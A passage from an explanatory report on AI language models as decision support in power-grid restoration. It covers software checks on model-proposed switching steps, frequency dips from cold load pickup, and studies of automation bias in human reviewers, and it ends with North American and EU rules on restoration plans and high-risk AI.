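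Either rule would have stopped the invented answer of 127 MW, because no tool had produced that number. But the model still fills in the inputs. If it runs the calculation for bus 41 when the operator asked about bus 14, the answer will match the solver's output and still be wrong. Software can reduce this risk by showing the inputs next to the result, or by taking the bus number from the operator's selection on the screen.

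### Commands designed for checking

A language model's output is easiest to check when the model is allowed to express very little. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, by Chehade and Zhu, is an example. In dry, windy weather, utilities in wildfire areas switch off some transmission lines to keep them from starting fires. The power then takes other routes and may overload them. Switching off a few more lines can sometimes help, because power divides among all available paths and removing one changes the flow on the rest.

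Chehade and Zhu trained a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, to suggest which lines to open. Its answer must be either a list of "open" commands, each naming a line and sometimes its corridor, or the single command to do nothing. Software then checks that the answer follows this format, that each line is still in service, and that the plan opens no more than three additional lines. The software can also collect several plans from the model, check them with power-flow calculations, and keep the best valid one. If none passes, it defaults to doing nothing.

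The model learned in two stages. It first learned to imitate an optimiser that used the DC simplification. It then learned from 440 pairs of plans, where an AC power flow had shown which plan in each pair gave better voltages. On a 118-bus test grid, the AC calculation failed to find a solution in half the scenarios with the untrained model, and in fewer than 10% with either trained version. Among scenarios where the calculation succeeded for all the trained methods, the second stage also improved the typical voltages.

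A plain neural network with one hidden layer, trained on the same optimiser's solutions, had the lowest failure rate. Its typical cost was also low, though it produced more plans with very high costs. So the case for using a language model for this task depends on things the experiment didn't measure, such as accepting an operator's description of the situation in ordinary words. The evidence is also limited, since Chehade and Zhu had only 200 scenarios for both the first training stage and the tests.

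Restoration would need a larger set of commands, for energising lines, picking up load, changing voltages and joining islands. The same approach could work if each command had to include the information the software needs to check it. For example, a command to close a breaker might have to specify whether each side is live or dead. The software would compare this with the latest measurements and reject the command if both sides were live and it didn't include a synchronising check. That would catch the missing check at Birch before the step reached a relay.

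### What happens after a failed check

A check helps only if the system responds sensibly when a result fails the check. Rojas and colleagues call the right response safe failure: the system reports what went wrong and doesn't invent, extrapolate or quietly repair a value. They compared nine systems that use language models for grid tasks, including their own, and credited only theirs with both a separate check of the final result and safe failure. Of the other eight, four relied on the solver being right, two had some form of validation but no rule for failing safely, one let the model predict the results without a solver, and one was a roadmap rather than a working system.

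Rojas and colleagues chose both the systems and the criterion, so their own system's lead means little. Their finding that none of the other systems reports a conventional calculation of each action's physical effect before release is more convincing, because Rafy finds the same in a list of five earlier systems. Rafy's classification is a bit loose, since it counts GAIA, which its developers built to advise, as a system that executes actions. Neither comparison includes the restoration systems that Warrier, Chowdhury and their colleagues tested.

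When TwinGridShield rejects a command, it changes nothing, lists the limits the command would have broken, and refers the case to a person or a separately certified controller. Doing nothing is a good default during a wildfire shutoff, because the grid is still running. During a restoration, doing nothing is usually better than taking a bad step, but the substation batteries keep draining and the operator still needs a step that works.

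Finding a repair that passes the checks can be hard. Rojas and colleagues built an agent on GPT-4o that proposed changes to faulty test grids, ran a power flow after each change and tried again if problems remained. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases. The success rate fell from 62% on a 14-bus grid to 23% on a 57-bus grid, where the agent often ran out of attempts. GPT-4o is old, and a current model would probably do better. But even with perfect checks, the operator would have had no complete solution in more than half of these cases.

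### When 20 MW becomes 40

A steady-state check can also approve a step that makes the frequency fall dangerously. Suppose an island on a 50 Hz grid has 200 MVA of generation with an inertia constant of 4 seconds. This means that the rotating machines store enough energy to supply their full rating for four seconds. The operator connects a block of 20 MW. Before the governors respond, the frequency falls at

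$$\frac{\Delta P \, f}{2HS} = \frac{20 \times 50}{2 \times 4 \times 200} = 0.625 \text{ Hz per second}$$

where $\Delta P$ is the size of the block, $f$ the normal frequency, $H$ the inertia constant and $S$ the island's rating.

The governors have a droop of 5%, so a fall of 5% in frequency (2.5 Hz) would take the generators from no output to full output. The block is 10% of the island's rating, so the frequency settles a tenth of that amount below normal:

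$$0.05 \times 50 \times \frac{20}{200} = 0.25 \text{ Hz}$$

Suppose the feeder has been dead for hours and cold load pickup doubles the block to 40 MW. The frequency initially falls at 1.25 Hz per second and settles 0.5 Hz below normal.

The calculation assumes that all the generation comes from rotating machines with the same droop and enough spare capacity. It also assumes that the whole block connects at once, that demand doesn't fall with frequency, and that nobody adjusts the generators' set points in the meantime.

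The frequency dips below its settled value while the governors catch up, and the dip is deeper when they respond more slowly. In a simple model where the generators' output follows the governors with a lag of half a second, the frequency drops by about 0.35 Hz for the 20 MW block and 0.70 Hz for the 40 MW block. With a lag of two seconds, the drops are about 0.62 and 1.24 Hz. If some connected feeders have relays that trip at 49 Hz, picking up the larger block would disconnect them in an island with the two-second lag but not in one with the half-second lag.

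A power-flow calculation shows none of this because it assumes that the frequency is steady and that one generator supplies any missing power. Both blocks fit within the island's capacity, so both can pass the calculation if voltages and line loadings stay within limits.

Rules of thumb provide a partial check on frequency. *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* notes that operators commonly limit each block to 5% of the generation online, which would be 10 MW here. PJM's percentages would allow 30 MW if all the generators were hydro units. Such rules don't account for the island's inertia or for fast equipment such as batteries, so they can be too strict for some islands and too lax for others. A black start needs checks on both voltage and frequency. Chowdhury and Li's checks cover voltage but not frequency. The paper's planner limits the lowest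 frequency directly, but it can't check voltage because it uses a DC power flow.

Demand can also jump after a load is connected. *Data Center-Aware Load Pickup in Power System Restoration* (2026) simulates a 39-bus grid in which data centres change their demand within a tenth of a second. The controller is given the maximum size of these changes but not their timing. Two of the three methods it compares check the frequency and its rate of change at each step, and one of those two also repeats its checks when the controls haven't changed. The same caution would suit cold load pickup. A dynamic simulation should use the largest plausible block of load, because one that uses the 20 MW from the log will underestimate the dip if the actual load is higher.

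### Checks that use the same records as the model

TwinGridShield gives the clearest figures on how wrong data affects a check. With correct data, the check let through none of the 421 unsafe commands. But Rafy labeled the commands as safe or unsafe using the same grid model as the check, and acknowledges that the result confirms only that the program applies its own rules correctly.

Rafy then made the real grid differ from the one in the program. In one test, every line could carry less power than its recorded rating. In another, the real load at each bus was randomly higher or lower than the measured load. The figures give the share of unsafe commands that the program accepted:

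| Size of the error | Real line ratings below the record | Real loads above or below the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 10.24% | 1.94% |
| Up to 10% for loads, exactly 10% for ratings | 16.85% | 4.02% |
| Up to 20% for loads, exactly 20% for ratings | 30.09% | 5.63% |

The 30% is therefore a share of the unsafe commands, not of all commands. It applies when a line recorded at 100 MW can carry only 80 MW. The values also depend on the ratings, which Rafy invented because the test grid has no suitable ones. A grid with more spare capacity would probably give lower figures.

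Wrong ratings did more damage in the tests than wrong loads because the ratings all erred in the same direction, while the random load errors partly cancelled out. In a real restoration, load errors would also go mostly in one direction, because cold load pickup makes nearly every block larger than its last recorded value, possibly twice as large. The tests therefore probably understate the effect of wrong loads. They also left out wrong switch positions, which are among the most likely errors after a blackout.

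One remedy is a safety margin. Checking every line against 80% of its recorded rating would have caught all the unsafe commands in the 20% ratings test. But where the records were right, it would also have rejected safe commands, and each rejection could delay the operator by minutes. Rafy didn't measure this trade-off.

A check adds much less protection when it uses the same records as the model. Suppose a model proposes an unsafe step 2% of the time and a check misses 5% of unsafe steps. If these failures are independent, an unsafe step gets through 0.1% of the time. Now suppose half of the unsafe proposals come from a wrong record that the check also uses, so the check misses all of them. Unsafe steps then get through 1.05% of the time, about ten times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) argues more generally that agreement between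 a model and a check provides no independent assurance if both depend on the same corrupted evidence.

If the utility updated neither its restoration plan nor its line data after putting two miles of the line from Birch to Cedar underground, the model would recommend 235 kV and the AC power flow would predict a safe 241 kV. The operator would see no conflict between the two results, but the line would go to about 259 kV. A second power-flow program from another vendor would protect only against a fault in the first program if it loaded the same line data.

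Independent protection requires a different source of information. The angle-checking relay at Birch provides it for one kind of error, and software can provide some by comparing each prediction with what the grid does. In the 200 MVA island, for example, the operator could first connect a feeder that carried 5 MW before the blackout. The frequency should settle about 0.06 Hz lower. If it settles 0.12 Hz lower, the load has probably doubled, and the software should double its estimate for the 20 MW block before anyone connects it. The test takes time and works only if the two feeders serve similar customers, but it uses a measurement that neither the model nor the earlier checks relied on.

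## What human checking achieves under time pressure

When an operator connects a 5 MW feeder to see how the frequency reacts, the result comes from the grid, not from the records. A call to the crew at Birch can also bring in new information. Operators could therefore catch errors that pass every software check. Both TenneT's GridOptions and the EU's legal duty of human oversight rely on a person who can recognise and refuse bad advice. During a restoration, though, that person may have two minutes to judge a step that looks sensible.

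### Approving a step and verifying it

Step 7 of the invented list for Alder, Birch and Cedar is to bring the voltage at Birch to 235 kV or lower and then close breaker B-15. An operator who reads this, finds nothing odd and clicks "accept" has approved the step without doing the extra work of verifying it.

The operator has to look up the line in the current restoration plan, because the passage the model shows as its source comes from the previous edition. The current plan lists 215 kV, so this check alone would catch the error.

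The operator also has to confirm the state of the equipment from a source that the model didn't use. If the model read the breaker positions from SCADA, checking the SCADA screen adds no new evidence. A crew member in the substation can provide some, if the operator asks an open question. "What voltage do you have on the busbar?" could reveal that Elm has made it live, but if the operator asks "The busbar's dead, isn't it?", the crew member might just agree.

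Finally, the operator should estimate the physical effect. For the line to Cedar, a rough estimate would show that 235 kV is far too high a starting voltage. The estimate would catch the error even if the plan were out of date, but only if the operator knew about the underground cable.

If each step takes one minute for the plan, three for the call and one for the estimate, verifying fifty steps would take more than four hours, about half the time a substation battery is designed to last. Some of this isn't extra work, since an operator without a model would also have to call the crew. The 127 MW answer and the errors in the Birch list all looked normal, so an operator who saved time by verifying only the steps that looked odd would have missed them.

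### Which errors reviewers notice

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 2,784 participants, shows how much the type of error matters. Online workers saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors.

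The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. The workers judged about two-thirds of the seven correctly, not much better than the 57% they would have scored by saying that every table had an error. They caught 82% of mistyped numbers, such as those with two digits mixed up, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules, although a summary of the rules was on the screen.

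In the Birch list, breaker B-13 resembles a misspelling, the old voltage limit resembles a figure from the wrong year, and the missing synchronising check is an error of understanding. Software can reject B-13 every time, so control rooms need people most for errors like the missing check, which the workers were worst at catching. Operators should do much better than the workers' 31%, because they know what happens when two islands join out of step, while the workers had only a short tutorial on emissions accounting.

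Half of the workers had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They accepted more wrong figures than the other workers did but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but there was no difference in a model that controlled for personal characteristics and time spent. The abstract's warning about cognitive shortcuts is therefore stronger than the result supports. The effect may still matter in a control room, where accepting a wrong step usually does more harm than rejecting a right one. If operators have to propose an alternative before they can reject a step, they will probably reject too few.

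A bonus for the most accurate tenth of the workers had no clear effect, so urging operators to be careful may not achieve much either. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. No group worked without AI suggestions, so we can't tell whether the suggestions made people worse at the task.

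### Experts in a hurry

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and discount contrary information. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In each round, they assessed half of the images under time pressure.

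The AI estimates improved the experts' results overall, though practice may explain some of the gain, since everyone did the unaided round first. But about 7% of the time, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's estimate. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6% and 11%. Time pressure didn't make these switches more common, but the experts relied more on the AI when they were short of time, and the wrong answers they switched to were further from the truth.

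Most of the influence of advice is subtler than a complete switch. Researchers often measure it as

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

where $I$ is a person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final answer. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that the person adopted it completely. In a related analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure.

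Suppose an operator expects a feeder to draw 40 MW after a long outage, but the model's estimate is 20 MW because it used the last reading in the log. With $w$ at 0.5, the operator settles on 30 MW. Averaging is sensible when two estimates are independent and equally good, but here the model has left out cold load pickup. The operator checked the advice and still ended up 10 MW further from the actual load than their original estimate.

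More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided answers. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found mixed results on whether experts show automation bias, even among studies where the AI had the same role. Many studies also didn't test the system's intended users.

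It's also unclear whether operators count as experts here. They know their grid very well, but most have probably never carried out a black start outside a simulator, so they may notice a bad line limit but miss a bad restoration sequence.

The effect of time pressure probably depends on the task. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when short of time, and another in which they relied on it less. An operator in a hurry might accept a suggested step without checking it, or ignore the screen and follow the paper plan.

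### Refusing advice that is right

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake, comparing 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age. In each round, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They usually then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

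In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials with correct and wrong advice together. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public, using a model that adjusts for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the comparison seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right, saw correct advice and changed nothing would then count as rejecting it. The comparison uses 1,592 trials, close to the total we would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine,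 that total would be about 1,560.

Both the cadets and the public seem to have refused a lot of help that they needed, though the estimates are crude. About half of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice. The cadets kept their first answer in 229 of these and changed it in about 29. If their first answers were wrong as often as in the practice rounds (23%), about 59 of these trials started with a mistake, so the cadets accepted the correction about half the time. The same calculation for the public gives about a fifth.

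The comparison can't show that military training made the difference, because the cadets answered in 2025, three years after the public, and knew more about AI. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when told that it wasn't. This information made little difference to the public's answers.

Refusing good advice can be disastrous. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the US warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. During a grid restoration, an operator might dismiss a correct warning that a busbar is live, or spend ten minutes doubting a safe step while the batteries drain.

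### One grid operator and a neural network

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test much closer to grid operation. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used a replica control room to test ACAT, a neural network that recommends how to prevent overloads and voltage problems. ACAT isn't a language model, and the simulated grid was running, not blacked out. The published findings also come from one pilot participant, so they can show what might go wrong but not how often.

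The participant worked through seven scenarios on a 118-bus grid, each with and without ACAT. He was slower with it in four of them. In one, his time rose from 468 to 918, presumably in seconds, even though he had already solved the scenario without ACAT. The second time is just over the 15 minutes that the study's manual allowed for correcting a dangerously low voltage. But his solution with ACAT was better because it required about half as much change to the grid.

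He said that interpreting the recommendations took longer than solving the problems without them. ACAT used bus numbers, while operators know substations by name. It also recommended disconnecting customers too often. Disconnection is a last resort, and he solved every scenario without it. A language model could easily replace the numbers with names, though somebody would have to check that the names were right. Advice that conflicts with normal practice is a harder problem, because the operator has to work out whether the tool has found something unusual or made a mistake.

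In another scenario, the participant used ACAT and found a complete solution in the simulator. He then carried out a shorter version on the simulated live grid, confident that he didn't need to switch a reactor. This left some values outside their limits. Checking a plan is therefore not enough if the operator then carries out a different one. Software could reduce this risk by comparing each command with the matching step in the checked plan.

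In the hardest scenario, the usual analysis program failed to find a solution, so the participant had only the written procedures and, in one of the two runs, ACAT. He solved the scenario with ACAT but still trusted the procedures much more, and he said he had too little experience with the tool to know how reliable it was. That was reasonable, and operators would probably feel the same about a language model they had seen only in a demonstration.

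### Repeating an instruction back

Operators often instruct someone else by telephone to carry out a step. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, requires three-part communication in its standard COM-002. The operator gives the instruction, the receiver repeats it, and the operator confirms or corrects the repetition. The receiver may use different words as long as the content is right.

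If the operator says "close B-15 at Birch" and the crew hears B-16, the operator can catch the mistake when the crew repeats the instruction, before anyone connects 30 MW by accident. Repeating it takes only a few seconds.

Three-part communication doesn't catch an instruction that was wrong when the operator issued it. A crew can repeat "close B-12" perfectly and still join two islands out of step. The crew might object to "close B-13" if no such breaker exists, but they would catch that error because they know the substation, not because they repeated the instruction. Operators can make better use of that knowledge by stating each step's purpose. If the instruction is "close B-16 to pick up 8 MW", the crew can answer that B-16 feeds 30 MW.

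When an operator reads out an instruction written by a model, having the listener repeat it can look like a better check than it is. The operator compares the repetition with the text on the screen, so the two can match even if nobody has compared that text with the restoration plan.

### How errors add up over 50 steps

Suppose a model gets 2% of its steps wrong and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in 50 steps is

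$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 64\%$$

If the operator catches 80% of the errors, 0.4% of the steps are still wrong when somebody carries them out:

$$1 - (1 - 0.02 \times 0.20)^{50} \approx 18\%$$

The 80% is close to what the online workers achieved on misspelt numbers and figures from the wrong year. Weaker checking gives much worse results:

| Quality of the check | Steps still wrong | Chance of at least one error in 50 steps |
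|---|---|---|
| No check | 2% | 64% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 0.4% | 18% |
| Hurried, catches 50% | 1% | 39% |
| Catches 31%, as with errors of understanding | 1.38% | 50% |
| Catches 80%, but misses every error from a shared wrong record, which causes half of them | 1.2% | 45% |

The last row applies when the operator relies on the same wrong record as the model. Calling the crew helps in that case because it replaces the record with direct observation.

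Correlation between the steps concentrates errors in fewer restorations. Suppose the 50 steps form ten groups of five consecutive steps, and one wrong belief about the grid spoils a whole group. If each group has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of any error falls to 18% even without a check, but the average number of wrong steps is still one per restoration. The operator might catch the wrong belief at the first step, or might share it and approve all five.

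A more accurate model won't necessarily reduce uncaught errors in proportion, because people may check it less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose the model's error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.5%, but operators then catch only 40% of errors instead of 80%. The chance that at least one error goes uncaught in 50 steps falls only from 18% to 14%, even though the model makes a quarter as many errors.

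Careful operators will also reject some correct steps. If they reject 5% of them, a 50-step restoration would have about 2.5 needless rejections and 0.8 caught errors. About three in four rejections would then be mistakes, and operators who noticed this might start to trust the model too much.

### When checking costs more time than it saves

The average time for a step, including the time lost to errors, is

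$$T = c + eR$$

where $c$ is the time needed to decide on the step, $e$ is the share of steps that are wrong when carried out, and $R$ is the time lost to one error. The following figures are invented. An operator working from the plan needs six minutes per step, including a three-minute call, and gets 0.5% of steps wrong. Verifying the model's step takes five minutes and leaves 0.4% wrong. A hurried check skips the call, takes two minutes and leaves 1% wrong.

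| Method | Time for 50 steps if an error costs 1 hour | Time if an error costs 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 5.3 hours | 8.0 hours |
| Model with full verification | 4.4 hours | 6.6 hours |
| Model with hurried check | 2.2 hours | 7.7 hours |
| Model with full verification, but two extra minutes to interpret each step | 6.0 hours | 8.2 hours |

The last row resembles the PNNL participant's experience. The model costs time here even though the operator makes slightly fewer errors than without it.

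The hurried check is fastest when errors cause little delay, and it remains faster than full verification until an error causes more than about eight hours of delay. Operators may therefore be right to skip the call for a step they can easily undo, such as reconnecting a small feeder in a strong island. Joining two islands or energising a line that a crew may be working on is different, because a mistake can destroy equipment or kill somebody. It makes sense to decide in advance which steps always need full verification, because an operator in the middle of a restoration is badly placed to make that decision.

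### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A common suggestion is to have operators decide on a step before they see the model's advice. This gives them an answer of their own to defend and makes disagreement visible. Participants in both the pathology and the aircraft experiments answered first, and some still gave up correct answers after seeing the advice. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so we don't know how much the order helps. Deciding first also removes most of the time saving, since the operator has to work out every step anyway, so it's best suited to the few steps where an error would do serious damage.

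In theory, a second checker could help a great deal. If two people each catch 80% of errors independently, together they catch 96%, and the chance of missing at least one error in 50 steps falls from 18% to about 4%. But the second checker won't be independent after seeing the model's step and a colleague's approval. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestions. The second checker should therefore start from the plan and the crew's report. None of the experiments above tested pairs of checkers, and in a real restoration the second person would often have other urgent work.

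Beck and colleagues also propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. In a control room, an operator could then reject a step and leave a colleague or the planning software to look for a replacement.

Showing the source beside each step would make comparison faster, but the emissions trial suggests that people would still miss errors. The workers had the original table on the same screen as the AI's figure, yet they missed about 23% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category and 69% of the errors of understanding. Longer explanations aren't a safe substitute, because Ziadeh and Knoche found that the same kind of explanation increased people's confidence in some studies and their doubts in others.

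Training operators with faulty advice could plausibly help, but the evidence is indirect. In the emissions trial, half of the workers saw three wrong figures at the start and the other half saw three correct ones. This made no meaningful difference to how well they judged the rest, but three examples are very few, and the workers may not have noticed the errors. A useful drill would tell operators afterwards which steps were wrong and how they could have found out. It should also include plenty of correct advice, or operators may learn to reject everything. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that operators should also know where the model has performed well and where it has failed.

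There is little direct evidence on whether practice without the model preserves skill. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a single-author review, lists gradual loss of skill among the reasons people working with AI often make worse decisions than the AI alone. The case for practising unaided doesn't depend much on that review. Blackouts are rare, so operators learn restoration mostly in drills. If every drill includes the model, they will never practise working without it, as they would have to if the data link failed. A utility could run some drills without the model and record times and errors in both kinds. After a few years it would know whether its operators were losing the skill and whether the model was saving them time.

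## Binding rules on restoration and on AI

North American utilities must run restoration drills, but they don't have to include a language model in them. The rules that require the drills bind the organisations that run grids and hardly mention their software. The EU's AI Act regulates software according to its purpose and doesn't mention restoration. A utility that wants a model's guidance after a blackout therefore has to read two sets of rules that were written without this use in mind. It will mostly find that nothing forbids the use, but this doesn't mean that anyone has considered and permitted it.

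### Plans, tests and drills in North America

NERC standard EOP-005-3, *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, applies to transmission operators (here meaning the companies, not their control-room staff) and generator operators. It also applies to any transmission owner or distribution provider named in a transmission operator's restoration plan. Each transmission operator's reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees a wider area of the grid, must approve its plan.

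The plan must describe the black-start stations in some detail. Alberta's version of the standard, AESO's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (2023), requires each unit's name, location, type and capacity in megawatts and megavars, as well as the initial switching for the cranking paths. As in South Australia, an operator cannot tell from this information whether a station will work during a blackout.

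The companion standard EOP-006-3, NERC's *System Restoration Coordination*, covers the reliability coordinator's own plan. That plan starts to apply when black-start stations re-energise a dead area, or when neighbouring areas have separated. Version 3 of the two standards sets these deadlines:

| Duty | When |
|---|---|
| Transmission operator reviews its plan and submits it | Every year |
| Reliability coordinator approves or rejects a submitted plan | Within 30 days |
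| Transmission operator submits a revised plan after an unplanned permanent change to the grid that affects it | Within 90 days |
| Transmission operator verifies that the plan works | At least every five years |
| Generator operator tests each black-start unit | At least every three years |
| Operators train in restoration | Every year |
| Field crews with unusual restoration tasks train | Two hours every two years |
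| Reliability coordinator holds restoration drills | Twice a year |

Under EOP-005-3, a utility that verifies its restoration plan by simulation must run dynamic simulations as well as power flows, so the standard already covers the dips in frequency that most checks on language models ignore. But the verification, required every five years, covers only the plan, so nobody will have simulated a step that a model improvises during a restoration. The standard doesn't forbid such a step, because it also requires the plan to contain general strategies, which operators use when the detailed steps don't fit.

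Outdated instructions are a similar case. Burying two miles of the line from Birch to Cedar is a planned, permanent change, so if it affects the restoration plan, the utility must submit a revised plan beforehand. The utility must also keep the latest approved plan in its main and backup control rooms. It could do both and still leave last year's plan in the model's search index, because the standard doesn't mention search indexes.

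FERC, the US energy regulator, says EOP-005-3 is meant to set out the roles and responsibilities of the entities that support a restoration. A language model isn't one of those entities, so anything it contributes counts as the utility's own work.

### The certified operator

NERC's standard PER-003 requires reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities (which match generation to demand) to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate for that role. Under TOP-001, the transmission operator acts itself or issues operating instructions, which recipients must follow unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A crew that knew Birch was live could therefore lawfully refuse to close B-12 without a synchronising check.

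A certified operator may take advice from software, and these standards do not exclude language models. The operator remains responsible for an instruction no matter who or what worded it, and COM-002 requires the listener to repeat it back.

The rules are less clear when a model issues the commands. The standards allow automatic switching, which relays do every day, and don't ban a model from doing the same. But a model can't hold a certificate, so a utility that let one choose and carry out the steps unsupervised would struggle to show that a certified person was doing the job. The utility would have a much better case if a certified operator watched each step and could stop the next one.

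### Cybersecurity and the cloud

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, known as CIP, restrict a language model more than the restoration standards do. They apply to a device if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes of the time it was needed. Utilities sort the systems built from such devices into high, medium and low impact. For the upper two levels, they have to:

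- keep networked equipment inside a defined electronic perimeter and control all remote access to it
- control physical access to the equipment
- authorise and document changes to the software
- look for new security patches at least every 35 days
- manage the risks from suppliers.

A model that can close breakers through SCADA clearly meets the 15-minute test. A model that recommends steps can do harm only if a person acts on its advice, but that may happen within two minutes. NERC's guidance on the test includes situational awareness among the relevant functions, and a recommendation based on live breaker positions is hard to separate from that function. A utility would be wise to assume that the test covers a model that makes such recommendations. A model that searches a copy of the plan on a separate computer probably falls outside the test.

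The CIP standards make it very difficult to run a control function lawfully in a vendor's shared data centre, although they don't prohibit cloud services by name. Their drafters wrote them for specific, identifiable equipment, and a utility can't easily document the data centre's locks, access lists and software versions. A vendor that replaces its model without notice creates a further problem, because the utility must authorise software changes before they happen.

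Information is easier to move to the cloud. Since January 2024, revised versions of CIP-004 and CIP-011 have given utilities a workable way to keep protected information with a cloud provider, provided that the utility controls who can use it. Network diagrams and SCADA addresses would usually need this protection. In 2023, NERC opened a project on cloud services that do more than store information. NERC revises the CIP standards often, so utilities need to check the current version before buying anything.

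### The European restoration rules and the British targets

Regulation 2017/2196 governs restoration in the EU. According to EUR-Lex's summary of the regulation, *Network code on electricity emergency and restoration*, a grid is in the blackout state when part or all of the transmission system has stopped operating, and in the restoration state while all activity aims to re-establish operation and keep it secure.

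Each system operator must design a restoration plan that identifies the substations essential to it and the black-start sources needed to rebuild the grid from within. When a synchronous area splits, the system operators in each part appoint one of themselves as frequency leader to manage the frequency there. A resynchronisation leader coordinates the joining of two parts. Distributors and large users named in the plan must carry out the system operator's instructions without undue delay. All of these roles belong to organisations, so a language model could help a frequency leader but couldn't be appointed as one.

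The regulation requires black-start stations to pass a test at least every three years, as in North America. System operators must review their plans with computer simulations at least every five years, the same interval that EOP-005-3 sets for verifying that a plan works. The EU rules are stricter about backup power. Voice communications, essential substations and the control room's critical tools must keep working for at least 24 hours without outside supply, whereas PJM plans on eight hours for substation batteries. (For substations, some smaller grids may use a shorter period.)

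Whether a language model counts as a critical tool depends on how it is used. A related EU regulation on system operation lists the critical functions, which include monitoring the grid, controlling switches, communicating with other control rooms and analysing security. An operator who uses a model to look up a page of the plan can do without it. But if the control room runs its security analysis through a model, that model is part of a critical tool, and a hosted version would need a data link and a data centre that both keep running for 24 hours during the blackout.

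After leaving the EU, Britain kept its own version of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), which UK ministers can amend separately. Great Britain has also added a deadline for restoring customers' power, which the EU text lacks. Under the Electricity System Restoration Standard, NESO must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand in the country within five days. It must have this capability by 31 December 2026.

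Measured nationally, Spain would have met both targets in 2025, when it restored 99.95% of demand in about 18 and a half hours. South Australia, where fallen towers delayed full supply for two weeks in 2016, would have missed the five-day target. The British standard rewards speed, which gives NESO a reason to want decision support, but it doesn't mention AI or specify how far operators may rely on such support.

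### When electricity software becomes high-risk

The EU's AI Act applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. *Recital 55* explains that a failure of such a system could endanger lives on a large scale. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the European Commission's draft guidelines also require the organisation using the system to be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. Transmission system operators are obvious candidates, but a small distributor without that status could use the same software without taking on the high-risk duties.

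The difficult term is "safety component", which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) redefined in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The law excludes AI that serves only the non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

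A company selling a tool that recommends switching steps could argue that the tool merely assists a user. The preamble gives this argument some support, because it excludes all systems intended solely for user assistance from having a safety function, while the article excludes only those intended for non-safety assistance. But the preamble can't override the article, and the argument leaves open what happens when the tool fails.

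The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples from the draft guidelines, treats a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. It excludes a system that detects anomalies for an operator to check, because this only adds information to the decision. A vendor could describe the same product as either type of system. The page also excludes a system that warns the control room of a coming outage, partly because a false warning doesn't cause an outage.

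That reason is the most useful one for restoration, because a false recommendation, such as closing B-12 out of step, can cause an outage, and advice to energise a line under maintenance could kill someone. The Commission relies on independent safety systems when it excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines. The vendor could argue that the angle-checking relay and the crew's own safety rules also work independently, but a relay at Birch doesn't protect against use of the old voltage limit for the line to Cedar. The law firm Cuatrecasas also notes that human involvement in the decision doesn't prevent a high-risk classification under the draft guidelines.

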